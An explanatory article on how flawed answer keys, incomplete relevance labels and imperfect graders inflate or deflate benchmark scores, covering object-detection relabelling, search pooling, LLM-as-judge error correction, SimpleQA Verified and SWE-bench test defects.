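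| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 → 43.1 | 61.2 → 55.6 | 35.9 → 41.0 | 65.3 → 26.7 |

With the new labels, every overall score on COCO and Pascal VOC fell, by up to 7 points, so the old labels had inflated them. The drop on COCO came from the smaller objects that annotators tend to skip. Grounding DINO's score fell from 40.1 to 28.0 on small objects and from 61.1 to 50.3 on medium ones, but hardly changed on large ones.

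Every score on Cityscapes rose with the new labels. These labels add objects that the detectors had already been finding, but they also leave out doubtful objects, which makes the test easier. When the team kept every object with more than half of the vote, the gains shrank from 2–10 points to 1–6 points.

With the new KITTI labels, the open-vocabulary models scored higher, probably because many detections previously counted as false alarms were real objects. The three models trained on KITTI's own labels lost between 39 and 51 points. Penquitt and colleagues call model rankings "largely stable", which is fair for COCO and Pascal VOC, where only adjacent models swapped places. But on KITTI the leader changed. RT-DETR was 49 points ahead of Grounding DINO on the old labels and is 12 points behind on the new ones. Grounding DINO also moved from fourth to second on Cityscapes.

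### How much of the fall on KITTI is inflation

The re-annotation also changed the task, so RT-DETR's 51-point drop does not show that the old labels inflated its score by that much. KITTI's creators had marked parts of many images as "don't care" regions, where they labelled nothing, so a detector lost no points for missing a distant row of parked cars there. The new labels cover these regions, and about 70 percent of the objects that Penquitt and colleagues count as missing lie inside them.

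Missing objects can't explain the whole fall either. RT-DETR's score on large objects dropped from 80.2 to 44.4, but only 235 of the 5,339 objects missing from the validation images were at least 40 pixels high. The boxes and classes must have changed too. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling policy for KITTI, so they wrote their own after studying the existing labels. The class "person sitting" grew from 222 objects to 1,030, and thousands of other boxes no longer line up with the old ones.

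Penquitt and colleagues also retrained RT-DETR on the new KITTI labels. It gained 34.1 points on the new labels but lost 44.0 on the old ones. They attribute the original models' drop in score to overfitting, meaning the models had learned the quirks of KITTI's labels instead of the general task. That is probably part of the cause, but the new labels have conventions of their own, and a model trained on either set does badly on the other. Grounding DINO's rise of 10 points is better evidence that the old labels were at fault, because that model had not been fitted to either set.

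The new answer keys are also incomplete. On COCO, 3,057 of the original boxes had no counterpart among the new labels. The team reviewed these boxes and found that two thirds showed real objects that belonged in the dataset, so the slower, more careful relabelling had missed about 2,000 objects that the first annotators had found.

### Documents that nobody judged

Search researchers have faced this problem for decades. A search benchmark has a collection of documents, a set of queries and a record of which documents are relevant to each query. People can't read millions of documents for every query, so the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared search evaluations that began in 1992, used *pooling*. In pooling, the organisers merge the top results from all the participating systems into a pool, and people judge only the documents in it. Everything outside the pool counts as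 irrelevant.

Zobel (1998) found in *How Reliable Are The Results Of Large-scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* that comparisons between systems in these evaluations appeared reliable, but recall was overestimated because many relevant documents had probably never entered the pool. Recall on DocRED was inflated for the same reason.

The comparisons are less reliable for a system that did not contribute to the pool, because any good documents it finds that no earlier system ranked highly count against it. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues, in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements*, call pooling inherently biased against such systems. The problem is worse in large collections. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007) point out in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* that a pool of fixed size covers a smaller share of the documents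 as the collection grows.

One remedy is a measure that ignores unjudged documents. In *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, Buckley and Voorhees (2004) showed that the standard measures cope badly with large gaps and proposed a new one, called bpref. For each document known to be relevant, it counts how many documents known to be irrelevant the system ranked higher:

bpref = (1/R) × Σ (1 − nᵣ / min(R, N))

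R is the number of documents judged relevant, and N is the number judged irrelevant. For each relevant document r, nᵣ is the number of documents judged irrelevant that rank above it, counting only the first R of them.

Suppose a query has two documents judged relevant and two judged irrelevant, and a system returns, in order, an unjudged document, a relevant one, an irrelevant one and the other relevant one. The first relevant document has no irrelevant documents above it and scores 1. The second has one irrelevant document above it and scores 0.5, so bpref, the average of the two, is 0.75. Average precision would be only 0.50, because it treats the unjudged document as irrelevant.

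Buckley and Voorhees found that bpref agrees closely with the standard measures when the judgements are complete and is more reliable when they aren't. They concluded that researchers could keep using collections with imperfect judgements. However, bpref only removes the penalty for returning unjudged documents, so a system that finds an excellent document nobody has judged still gets no credit for it.

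### One right answer among millions

Bpref also needs documents that people have judged irrelevant, and MS MARCO, one of the most widely used search benchmarks, doesn't have any. Its collection holds 8.8 million passages from web pages, and its questions were typed by people into the search engine Bing. For each question, an assessor saw ten passages and picked one, or occasionally more, that contained an answer. Of the 6,980 questions in the public development set, 94 percent have a single labelled passage.

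The usual score is the average *reciprocal rank* over all questions. The reciprocal rank for a question is 1 if the labelled passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on. A system that puts a better passage first and the labelled one second therefore loses half the credit for that question.

Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues (2021), in *Shallow pooling for sparse labels*, compared the labelled passages with the first results of a neural search system that had fallen to 30th place on the leaderboard. On the 5,112 questions where the two differed, paid crowd workers preferred the system's choice 58.6 percent of the time, without knowing which passage was which. A system that always returned the labelled passage would get a perfect score, even though people would more often prefer the lower-ranked system's results.

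For 500 of the questions, the team then asked which passage was best: the labelled one or one of the first results from several leading systems. They rescored 16 systems using the chosen passages as the new answer key. Every score went up, so the old labels had deflated them. The order near the top also changed a great deal. The system that had ranked highest of the 16 on the official leaderboard dropped to seventh, behind the one that had ranked 30th. Graded as a system's answers, the labelled passages scored 0.33, while the best real system scored 0.58.

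The new answer key has weaknesses too. Its candidates came mostly from the systems under test, which favours those systems over any that contributed none. The workers' choices were also noisy. When the system and the old label agreed on the best passage, the workers still preferred the system's second choice about a third of the time. But noise alone wouldn't make them favour the unlabelled passage.

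Researchers still report MS MARCO scores. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) reports them but warns that the labels are sparse, and adds a set of 200 questions with fuller labels.

The share of relevant documents left unlabelled varies widely between benchmarks. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) had GPT-4o judge the top 50 results for each query in a Chinese medical benchmark. GPT-4o rated an average of 9.11 documents per query relevant, where the answer key listed 0.81. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level searches over text and images, reports that people found missing labels for only about 3 percent of the top results they checked. Its builders had told annotators to look for similar queries and label each query's documents for the others too. The check covered only one search model's results,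 so it may have missed relevant documents that a different model would find.

### Letting models fill the gaps

Language models can now judge far more documents than people can, and several recent projects use them to fill gaps in old answer keys. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025) describes a test of this approach. The test removes one system's contributions from the pool, which leaves some of the documents that system found without judgements, and a language model then judges those documents. If the method works, the system should rank about where it did before.

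But models and people often disagree about individual documents. *ARHN* (2026) compared the verdicts of two people with those of three Qwen3 models on 500 passages that the answer key treated as irrelevant. Agreement between people and models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.31 and 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger models agreed with people somewhat more.

A model can judge relevance better if it first learns what a particular assessor considers relevant. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) trains a small classifier for each search topic on one person's judgements. As few as 128 judgements per topic make comparisons between systems more reliable than treating unjudged documents as irrelevant. The resulting ranking of systems has a correlation above 0.94 with the ranking based on human judgements. Filling gaps this way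 can therefore rank systems soundly even if many of the classifier's individual judgements are wrong.

### Better search, worse labels

The gaps matter more as search systems improve, because better systems return more relevant documents that nobody has judged. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) cites an earlier finding that, on a TREC collection, 50 percent of the unjudged documents in an older ranking model's top ten results were relevant. For newer models that reason before they rank, the figure was 86 to 88 percent.

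Their own study concerns chatbots that answer from documents a search system has retrieved. If the documents don't contain the answer, the chatbot should decline to respond. Grading this requires knowing which retrievals failed, and a convenient shortcut is to assume failure whenever the results include none of the labelled documents.

In one case, a user asks why glucose meters detect glucose but not other sugars. The search finds a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. The answer key lists another document that contains the same passage, but marks the one the search found as irrelevant. Under the shortcut, a chatbot gets the point for declining to answer but not for answering correctly.

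Kochergin and Konovalov tried four search systems of increasing quality on 858 questions and had the language model phi-4 read the top five results. Of the searches marked as failures, 28 percent had in fact found the answer with the weakest system, and 72 percent had with the strongest. Much of the increase arises because a better system has fewer real failures, so the mistaken ones make up a larger share. The benchmark's design also contributes, because its builders added near-miss documents as decoys and some of these contained the answer. Such decoys were behind 41 percent of the second-best system's mistaken failures.

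An overly generous judge could produce the same pattern, so the team ran several checks. When phi-4 was given documents retrieved for a different conversation, it accepted them only 4 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, working without the labels, confirmed 70 percent of the supposed failures for the weakest system and 21 percent for the strongest. Phi-4's figures, leaving out partial answers, were 68 and 10 percent. The share of confirmed failures was therefore lower for the strongest system with both judges, but the difference was larger with phi-4.

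In a further check, a chatbot built on the small model Qwen3-4B answered correctly in 62 to 67 percent of the cases that phi-4 had labelled mistaken failures and in 23 to 30 percent of those labelled real failures. Without any documents, it was correct 1 percent of the time, though it had been instructed not to answer in that situation. The team did not run this check on the strongest search system.

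The shortcut also made the chatbots look unable to tell good search results from bad. With the strongest search system, the team measured how often a chatbot was more confident in a case where the documents were sufficient than in one where they weren't. Guessing would give 50 percent. Under the shortcut, Qwen3-4B and two related models scored between 50 and 54 percent. When phi-4 read the documents and classified them as sufficient or not, Qwen3-4B scored 72 percent.

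## Free-form answers and the graders that mark them

A program can check a model's output against the key when the model picks a class or returns a document. But when the model writes its answer in words, the grader must also decide whether that answer means the same thing as the key, and can get this wrong even if the key is perfect. The grader may mark a correct answer wrong (a *false rejection*), which lowers the score, or mark a wrong answer correct (a *false acceptance*), which raises it.

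### Correct answers that don't match

Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how many correct answers exact match rejected. They took 301 questions from NQ-Open, a popular set of factual questions, and collected 1,490 different answers from 12 systems. Two people marked each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and a third settled the 202 cases where they disagreed.

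InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model released before ChatGPT, scored 12.6 percent by exact match and 71.4 percent when people marked the same answers. It tended to write long statements, while the reference answers were a few words long.

People accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. About half of these gave the reference answer in other words, such as "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar". Another 15 percent gave a different level of detail, such as "1960" versus "July 4, 1960" for when the 50th star was added to the American flag. About a fifth answered questions that have many valid answers, such as one asking for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. The Postal Service is a good answer, but the key doesn't list it.

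The remaining 14 percent came from faults in the question or the key. The date of the next episode of the television series *iZombie* depends on when somebody asks, so a stored answer becomes outdated. The key also wrongly gave the K'iche' as the largest ethnic group in Mexico.

### What each kind of grader gets wrong

Word overlap is the next step up from exact match. It treats both answers as bags of words and calculates F1 from the words they share. Suppose the reference answer is "8 September 2010". The wrong answer "8 September 2011" shares two of its three words and gets 0.67. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* gives a correct answer to the same question, "Amnesia: The Dark Descent was released on September 8, 2010." It contains all three words, but six others lower its precision, so it gets only 0.50. (The usual program ignores "the".)

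Simpler programs accept any answer that contains the reference answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) points out that an answer can contain the right words even when its overall meaning doesn't support them.

Long answers can share so few words with the reference that word overlap is of little use for judging correctness. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared four models' answers to 11,515 Reddit questions against reference summaries. The models scored between 0.57 and 7.58 percent on BLEU-1, a measure of shared single words.

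Other graders are designed to compare meanings. Kamalloo and colleagues tested BEM, a small model trained on pairs of answers that people had marked as equivalent or not. They also asked InstructGPT whether each system's answer was correct, given the question and the reference answer. The table shows three of the 12 systems. EMDR², which searches Wikipedia, had the highest exact-match score.

| Grader | InstructGPT, no examples | InstructGPT, 64 examples | EMDR² |
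|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 12.6% | 33.9% | 53.2% |
| Word overlap (F1) | 27.5% | 50.5% | 62.6% |
| BEM | 63.5% | 59.5% | 64.5% |
| InstructGPT as grader | 77.1% | 67.8% | 68.4% |
| People | 71.4% | 75.8% | 73.1% |

InstructGPT's exact-match score rose 21 points after it saw 64 sample questions and answers, but its score from human graders rose only 4 points. Most of the exact-match gain probably came from copying the samples' short style. EMDR² led on exact match but not when people graded the answers. Across all 12 systems, the exact-match ranking had a correlation of 0.23 with the human ranking, compared with 0.75 for the ranking with InstructGPT as grader.

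BEM and InstructGPT were still too strict as graders, by an average of 7.6 and 2.9 points. But the InstructGPT grader accepted too many of the long answers that InstructGPT had written without examples. People rejected 86 of these answers, often because they included invented details, and the grader accepted at least 30 of them. As a result, it ranked the two versions of InstructGPT in the wrong order. BEM accepted at least 18 of the 86, and GPT-4 at least 9.

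All three automated graders did about as badly as exact match when the reference answer was wrong or the question was ambiguous, so a better grader doesn't make up for a flawed answer key.

### The effect of a grader's errors on the score

If the two error rates are known, a short formula gives the score that a grader will produce:

Measured score = true score × (1 − r) + (1 − true score) × a

Here r is the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and a is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Take a grader with r at 10 percent and a at 15 percent:

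| True score | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 12% | 30% |
| 60% | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| 90% | 81% | 1.5% | 82.5% |

The same grader inflates a weak model's score and deflates a strong one's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the errors cancel when the true score equals a / (a + r), which is 60 percent here. As models improve beyond that point, they give fewer wrong answers for the grader to accept and more correct ones for it to reject, so it understates their scores by more, and a perfect model would score only 90 percent.

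Exact match accepts very few wrong answers, so the false acceptance rate, a, is close to zero and the score can only be too low. InstructGPT's drop from 71.4 to 12.6 percent implies a false rejection rate of about 82 percent.

Reversing the formula gives the true score:

True score = (measured score − a) / (1 − r − a)

For a measured score of 82.5 percent, this gives 0.675 / 0.75, or 90 percent. The divisor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. The measured gap between two models is their true gap multiplied by J, so a true gap of 70 points in the table becomes 52.5.

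Researchers have to estimate r and a by having people mark a sample of the answers, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected score. Lee and colleagues calculate that if r is 10 percent, a is 30 percent and the measured score is 30 percent, it takes about 200 human-marked answers to narrow the 95 percent confidence interval to 10 points, assuming an unlimited number of test questions.

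### Error rates of recent graders

Many papers report only how often the grader agrees with people. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), for instance, reports 98 percent agreement on questions with a single answer. A score from that grader could be up to two points too high or too low, or exactly right, depending on how many of its errors are wrong answers it accepted and how many are right answers it rejected.

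*Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives the full breakdown for a model that graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about legislation. People judged 72.0 percent of the answers correct, while the grader accepted 62.1 percent. The grader wrongly rejected 10.8 percent of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9 percent, so r is 15 percent and a is about 3 percent. Many of the rejected answers were factually consistent with the official answer but less specific. With these error rates, any model with a true score above about 18 percent would score too low.

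Graders make far fewer errors when the answers are whole numbers. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark based on South Korea's college entrance exam, compared GPT-5's verdicts with exact rules on 70,431 answers. GPT-5 was too lenient on 0.50 percent of them and too strict on 0.19 percent. Lenient errors were more than twice as common, so GPT-5's grading raised the average score by about 0.3 points, although the paper concludes that GPT-5 has no systematic tendency either way. The comparison leaves out the quarter of answers from which the rules couldn't extract a number, and these may be harder to grade.

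Smaller models also tend to err by accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models, 60 to 65 percent of the three best graders' errors were false acceptances. These graders sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems because the notation was unusual.

A weak grader can also hide differences between strong models. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues examined this in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (2026), using Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. They first cleaned the set. According to Ballon's dataset card, they edited 647 problems and tagged another 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading, for example because they asked for a proof or had no reference answer. They then compared two model graders and found that when the two disagreed, the weaker one was wrong 96.4 percent of the time.

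Models grade answers much more accurately when they are given the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, had models mark answers to the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, and compared the marks with those of a rule-based program. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when it judged the answers unaided and 0.98 when it compared them with the reference answer. With the reference answer, even a model with 1.7 billion parameters, a few hundred times smaller, reached 0.97. However, marks given this way depend on the reference answer being correct.

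### When the grader treats two models differently

The correction is unreliable if the grader's error rates depend on which model's answers it is marking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the grader, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower than Qwen before correction.

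Mistral Large graded Qwen's answers poorly, with a Youden's J of 0.38, and Gemma's barely better than chance, with a J of 0.09. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates made the result worse, leaving Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model's score with human-marked answers from that model put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, produced much the same pattern.

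This is an extreme case with unusually poor graders. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate, the raw verdicts were off by 4 to 5 points. That is still enough to put many pairs of models in the wrong order, so checking a grader on one model's answers doesn't show that it will grade another's fairly.

### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), has 4,326 short questions on obscure facts. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut the set to 1,000 questions and repaired both the answers and the grading. They rescored Gemini 2.5 Pro after each step, using the average of two figures: the share of all questions it got right and the share it got right among those it attempted.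 (The average is a harmonic mean, which the paper calls F1.)

| After this step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1% |
| Removing near-duplicates and other surplus questions | 1,218 | 54.0% |
| Fixing or removing questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5% |
| Accepting a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4% |
| Removing questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6% |

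The fourth step changed only the grading. The old instructions required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. One model lost a point for answering that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, because the reference answer was 8,282. The new key accepts any number from 8,199 to 8,365. The grading change alone raised Gemini's score by 1.9 points.

The new ranges allow answers to be off by about 1 percent for medium-sized numbers and 5 percent for large ones, while small counts must still match exactly. Some ranges could be too generous. For a question about the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the key now accepts any answer between 2,006,000 and 2,217,157, so a rough guess can earn the point.

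To find responses that were hard to grade, Haas and colleagues also ran the grader ten times on each response with high randomness, then read the responses whose grades varied most. As a result, the new instructions limit grading to the part of a response that directly answers the question. A response that lists several candidate answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn a point by listing every possibility.

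Correcting the answers and grading raised Gemini's score by 4.4 points in total, but removing the easiest questions lowered it by 2.8. Its final score is therefore almost the same as the original, even though the old answer key and grading had deflated it.

The team removed 145 of 1,218 questions because their sources conflicted, but that 12 percent isn't a fair estimate of SimpleQA's error rate. When choosing which near-duplicates to keep, the team had favoured questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. Because a wrong reference answer can cause correct answers to be marked wrong, this choice would have favoured questions with bad reference answers before anyone checked them.

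The screen may also have affected comparisons between models. Of the 13 models tested, three scored significantly lower on the new set: GPT-4o, which was part of the screen, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are closely related to another model in it. Their scores fell by 3.5 to 4.4 points, while most of the others changed by less than 2.

### Turning a written answer into a class name

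Image classification now has the same problem, because multimodal language models reply in words. In their March 2026 study, Kisel and colleagues asked models to choose one name from a list of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Some models often replied with a name that wasn't on the list, which strict grading marks wrong. A more forgiving method replaces the reply with the class name closest in meaning. It finds that name with a text encoder, which turns phrases into lists of numbers that a program can compare. In a third test, the models answered freely without the list, and the encoder again found the nearest class.

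These are the scores on ImageNet's original labels:

| Model | Replies not on the list | Exact class name required | Nearest class name | Free answer, then nearest class name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 26.8% | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 10.5% | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.9% | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |

LLaVA-OneVision gained 9.3 points from the nearest-name method, which means the method matched about a third of its off-list replies to the stored label. Strict grading had penalised it for not following instructions as well as for not recognising objects. InternVL3.5 nearly always chose from the list and gained almost nothing.

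LLaVA-OneVision gained another 9.3 points when it answered freely, but the task changed as well as the grading. A prompt containing 1,000 names seems to have hindered LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL and helped the other two models. GPT-4o led LLaVA-OneVision by 32 points under the strict rule and by 9 points with free answers.

The nearest-name method can also inflate scores, because it assigns every reply to a class, however poor the match. "Seagull", for example, isn't an ImageNet class. If a picture shows an albatross, the model answers "seagull" and the encoder matches that to "albatross", the model gets a point for naming the wrong bird.

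### Why multiple choice inflates

Multiple choice avoids the problem of comparing wordings, but gives the model help that it wouldn't have if it wrote its own answer. The simplest kind is the chance of a lucky guess. If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, a test with four options has a false acceptance rate of 25 percent and no false rejections. A model that knows 60 percent of the answers will score 70 percent on average.

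Wrong options that are easy to rule out raise scores much more. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o four options for each of 625 ImageNet pictures. It chose the stored label 99.6 percent of the time when the three wrong options were random classes, and 90.7 percent when they were classes that an image classifier often confuses with the stored one. With all 1,000 classes to choose from, it chose the stored label 74.7 percent of the time. Across the models tested, harder wrong options lowered scores by 10 to 15 percent.

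The options can even give away the answer without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the list of options alone. It got 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing would give 10 percent. GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of that exam's wrong options, which may differ in style from the correct ones. Qwen3-4B got 23 percent without the training, and models that can see the question may not rely on such clues, so the 41 percent doesn't measure how much any model's score is inflated.

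Chandak and colleagues also compared whether a model picked the right option on multiple-choice MATH problems with whether it could write the correct answer itself. Agreement was only 0.26, and in 85 percent of the mismatches, the model picked the right option but couldn't write the answer.

Multiple choice can also give a model credit for choosing a wrong label that would otherwise count against it. For 55 of the 625 pictures, the stored label was wrong according to the study's own relabelling, and none of the randomly chosen alternatives was correct. GPT-4o chose the stored label almost every time, presumably because it was the closest of the four options to what the picture showed. When it could choose from all 1,000 classes, it named a correct class for about 38 percent of these pictures.

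## Tests and queries used as the answer key

Many different programs can solve the same problem, so coding benchmarks check what a model's code does rather than whether it matches a stored program. For a software task, the grader runs the code against tests the model never sees. For a database question, it runs the model's query and a stored query, and gives the point if both return the same result. Nobody has to judge whether two wordings mean the same thing, but people wrote the tests and queries, and these reference answers have defects too.

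SWE-bench, the best-known software benchmark, came out in 2023 and takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an *issue*, a bug report or request on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the *patch*, or set of code changes, that a programmer wrote to resolve it. A model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes its own patch, which must pass every test in two groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the original fix, so they check the repair. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original fix, so they check that the model's patch hasn't broken anything else.

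In 2024, OpenAI had software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Three people reviewed each task, and 500 tasks became SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it soon became a standard part of new model announcements.

### How tests go wrong

Programmers write tests to confirm their own fix, often after discussing the details at length with colleagues, so the tests can be too strict or too weak to judge someone else's different solution.

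Some tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions. A strict test does this by requiring a detail that the task leaves open. One task asks for a tool in the code checker Pylint to read type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the original fix added. Many valid patches fail because they have no function with that name, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. Other tests check behaviour that the task never mentions. A single change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Models often fix that one correctly and still fail.

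Tests that leave part of a task unchecked raise scores. One task for the plotting library seaborn is to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data in its two inputs. The original test used only data with gaps in both inputs. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found a patch that passes this test but stops with an error when only one input has gaps.

A task description that contradicts the tests can raise or lower scores. In Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, programmers mistakenly made the "is not one of" operator behave like "is one of", and wrote tests that required the wrong behavior. They later fixed the mistake, but SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, kept the old tests. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model will therefore fail if it builds the operator correctly and pass if it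 repeats the mistake.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4 percent of the problems it had audited in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. It had audited only 138 of the 500 problems, those that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, so quoting 59.4 percent as the error rate of SWE-bench Verified overstates the finding more than threefold.

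About 49 of the 82 flawed problems had overly strict tests, 26 had tests for features that the task didn't mention, and 7 had other faults. The audit picked problems that a model had failed, so it was likely to find mostly tests that reject correct patches and to miss most tests that accept wrong ones. Nobody audited the other 362 problems, so 16 percent is a minimum for the share of flawed problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has estimated a lower share of 5 to 10 percent.

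If no patch could pass the 82 flawed problems, a perfect model would score 83.6 percent. The leading score at the time was 80.9 percent, up only six points in six months. But models were passing some of the flawed problems in ways that OpenAI identified.

### Fixes that models remember

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, for the web framework Django, requires a parameter called "edit_only", which the task doesn't explicitly ask for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

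OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, with 15 turns for each. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one task from a snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task and its fix when given only the task's ID.

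A recalled fix is still correct, so the tests should accept it. But strict tests give an unusually large advantage to models that remember the fix, because a model that has never seen it may fail with a different patch that works just as well. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, so two models that are equally good at fixing bugs could get noticeably different scores. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

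### Correct patches that fail

To estimate how many points models lose to strict tests, researchers must find correct patches among the failures. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, first had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task and its tests, and flagged a task if both models concluded that some reasonable, correct patch would fail. Among tasks that earlier reviews had classified, this method flagged 89 percent of those with strict tests and 4 percent of the sound ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23 percent.

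In one flagged task, a Django date field crashes if a request contains an enormous year. The instructions are only to stop the crash, but a fix fails the tests unless the field returns exactly "0-0-0".

The top 30 submissions to the leaderboard solved 31 percent of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88 percent of the others. The flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude loosen the strict requirements. They kept the loosened tests only if the unrepaired code still failed them and the original fix and other known solutions still passed. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61 percent passed the loosened ones. When Claude loosened the tests of tasks that neither model had flagged, 29 percent of the failed patches passed, most of them on just five tasks.

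If all the newly passing patches were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks. The median gain would be 45 tasks, or 9 points. These figures are upper limits, because a looser test also lets more wrong patches through, and Aggarwal and Hu inspected only a few of the newly passing patches.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) suggests a much smaller effect. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of three of the projects to review patches, including some that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch among the failures for only 1 of 27 issues. But the maintainers were deciding whether to accept a patch into the project, which depends on more than whether it works. When METR showed them original human fixes that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68 percent. They would therefore reject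 some working patches, and 27 issues is a small sample.

### Wrong patches that pass

Studies of weak tests take patches that passed and check whether they fail further tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original programmers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, first ran all of each project's existing tests, and 7.8 percent of the passing patches from three coding agents failed.

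The researchers then had a language model write tests on which a patch and the original fix would behave differently, and it succeeded for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. An issue may allow both behaviours, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 28.6 percent were certainly wrong. Altogether, they estimate that weak testing had inflated the agents' scores by about 6 points.

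One of the wrong patches was for a SymPy issue. In a certain mode, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it misidentified their coordinates as imaginary numbers. The patch turned off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

Later studies disagree about how often wrong patches pass the tests. UTBoost, which also has a language model write extra tests, found only 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose tests were insufficient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which shares some researchers with UTBoost, found far more. It had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 submissions, or about one in five. The submissions' scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the leader's score fell from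 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

Some of the new tests were themselves too strict. The SWE-ABS team found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks and corrected them by hand. Without the new tests for those tasks, the average loss is 11.2 points. The paper's main example is also debatable. The issue is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program, and 25 patches fail a new test that uses a non-text password, such as an integer. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

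*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this problem by checking each passing solution against the task description. An AI agent lists the task's requirements, looks for any that the solution may not meet, and writes tests for them. A test counts only if the reference solution passes it and a second agent agrees that the task asks for the behaviour being tested. A solution that fails such a test is counted as wrong.

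| Benchmark | Passing solutions found wrong | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |

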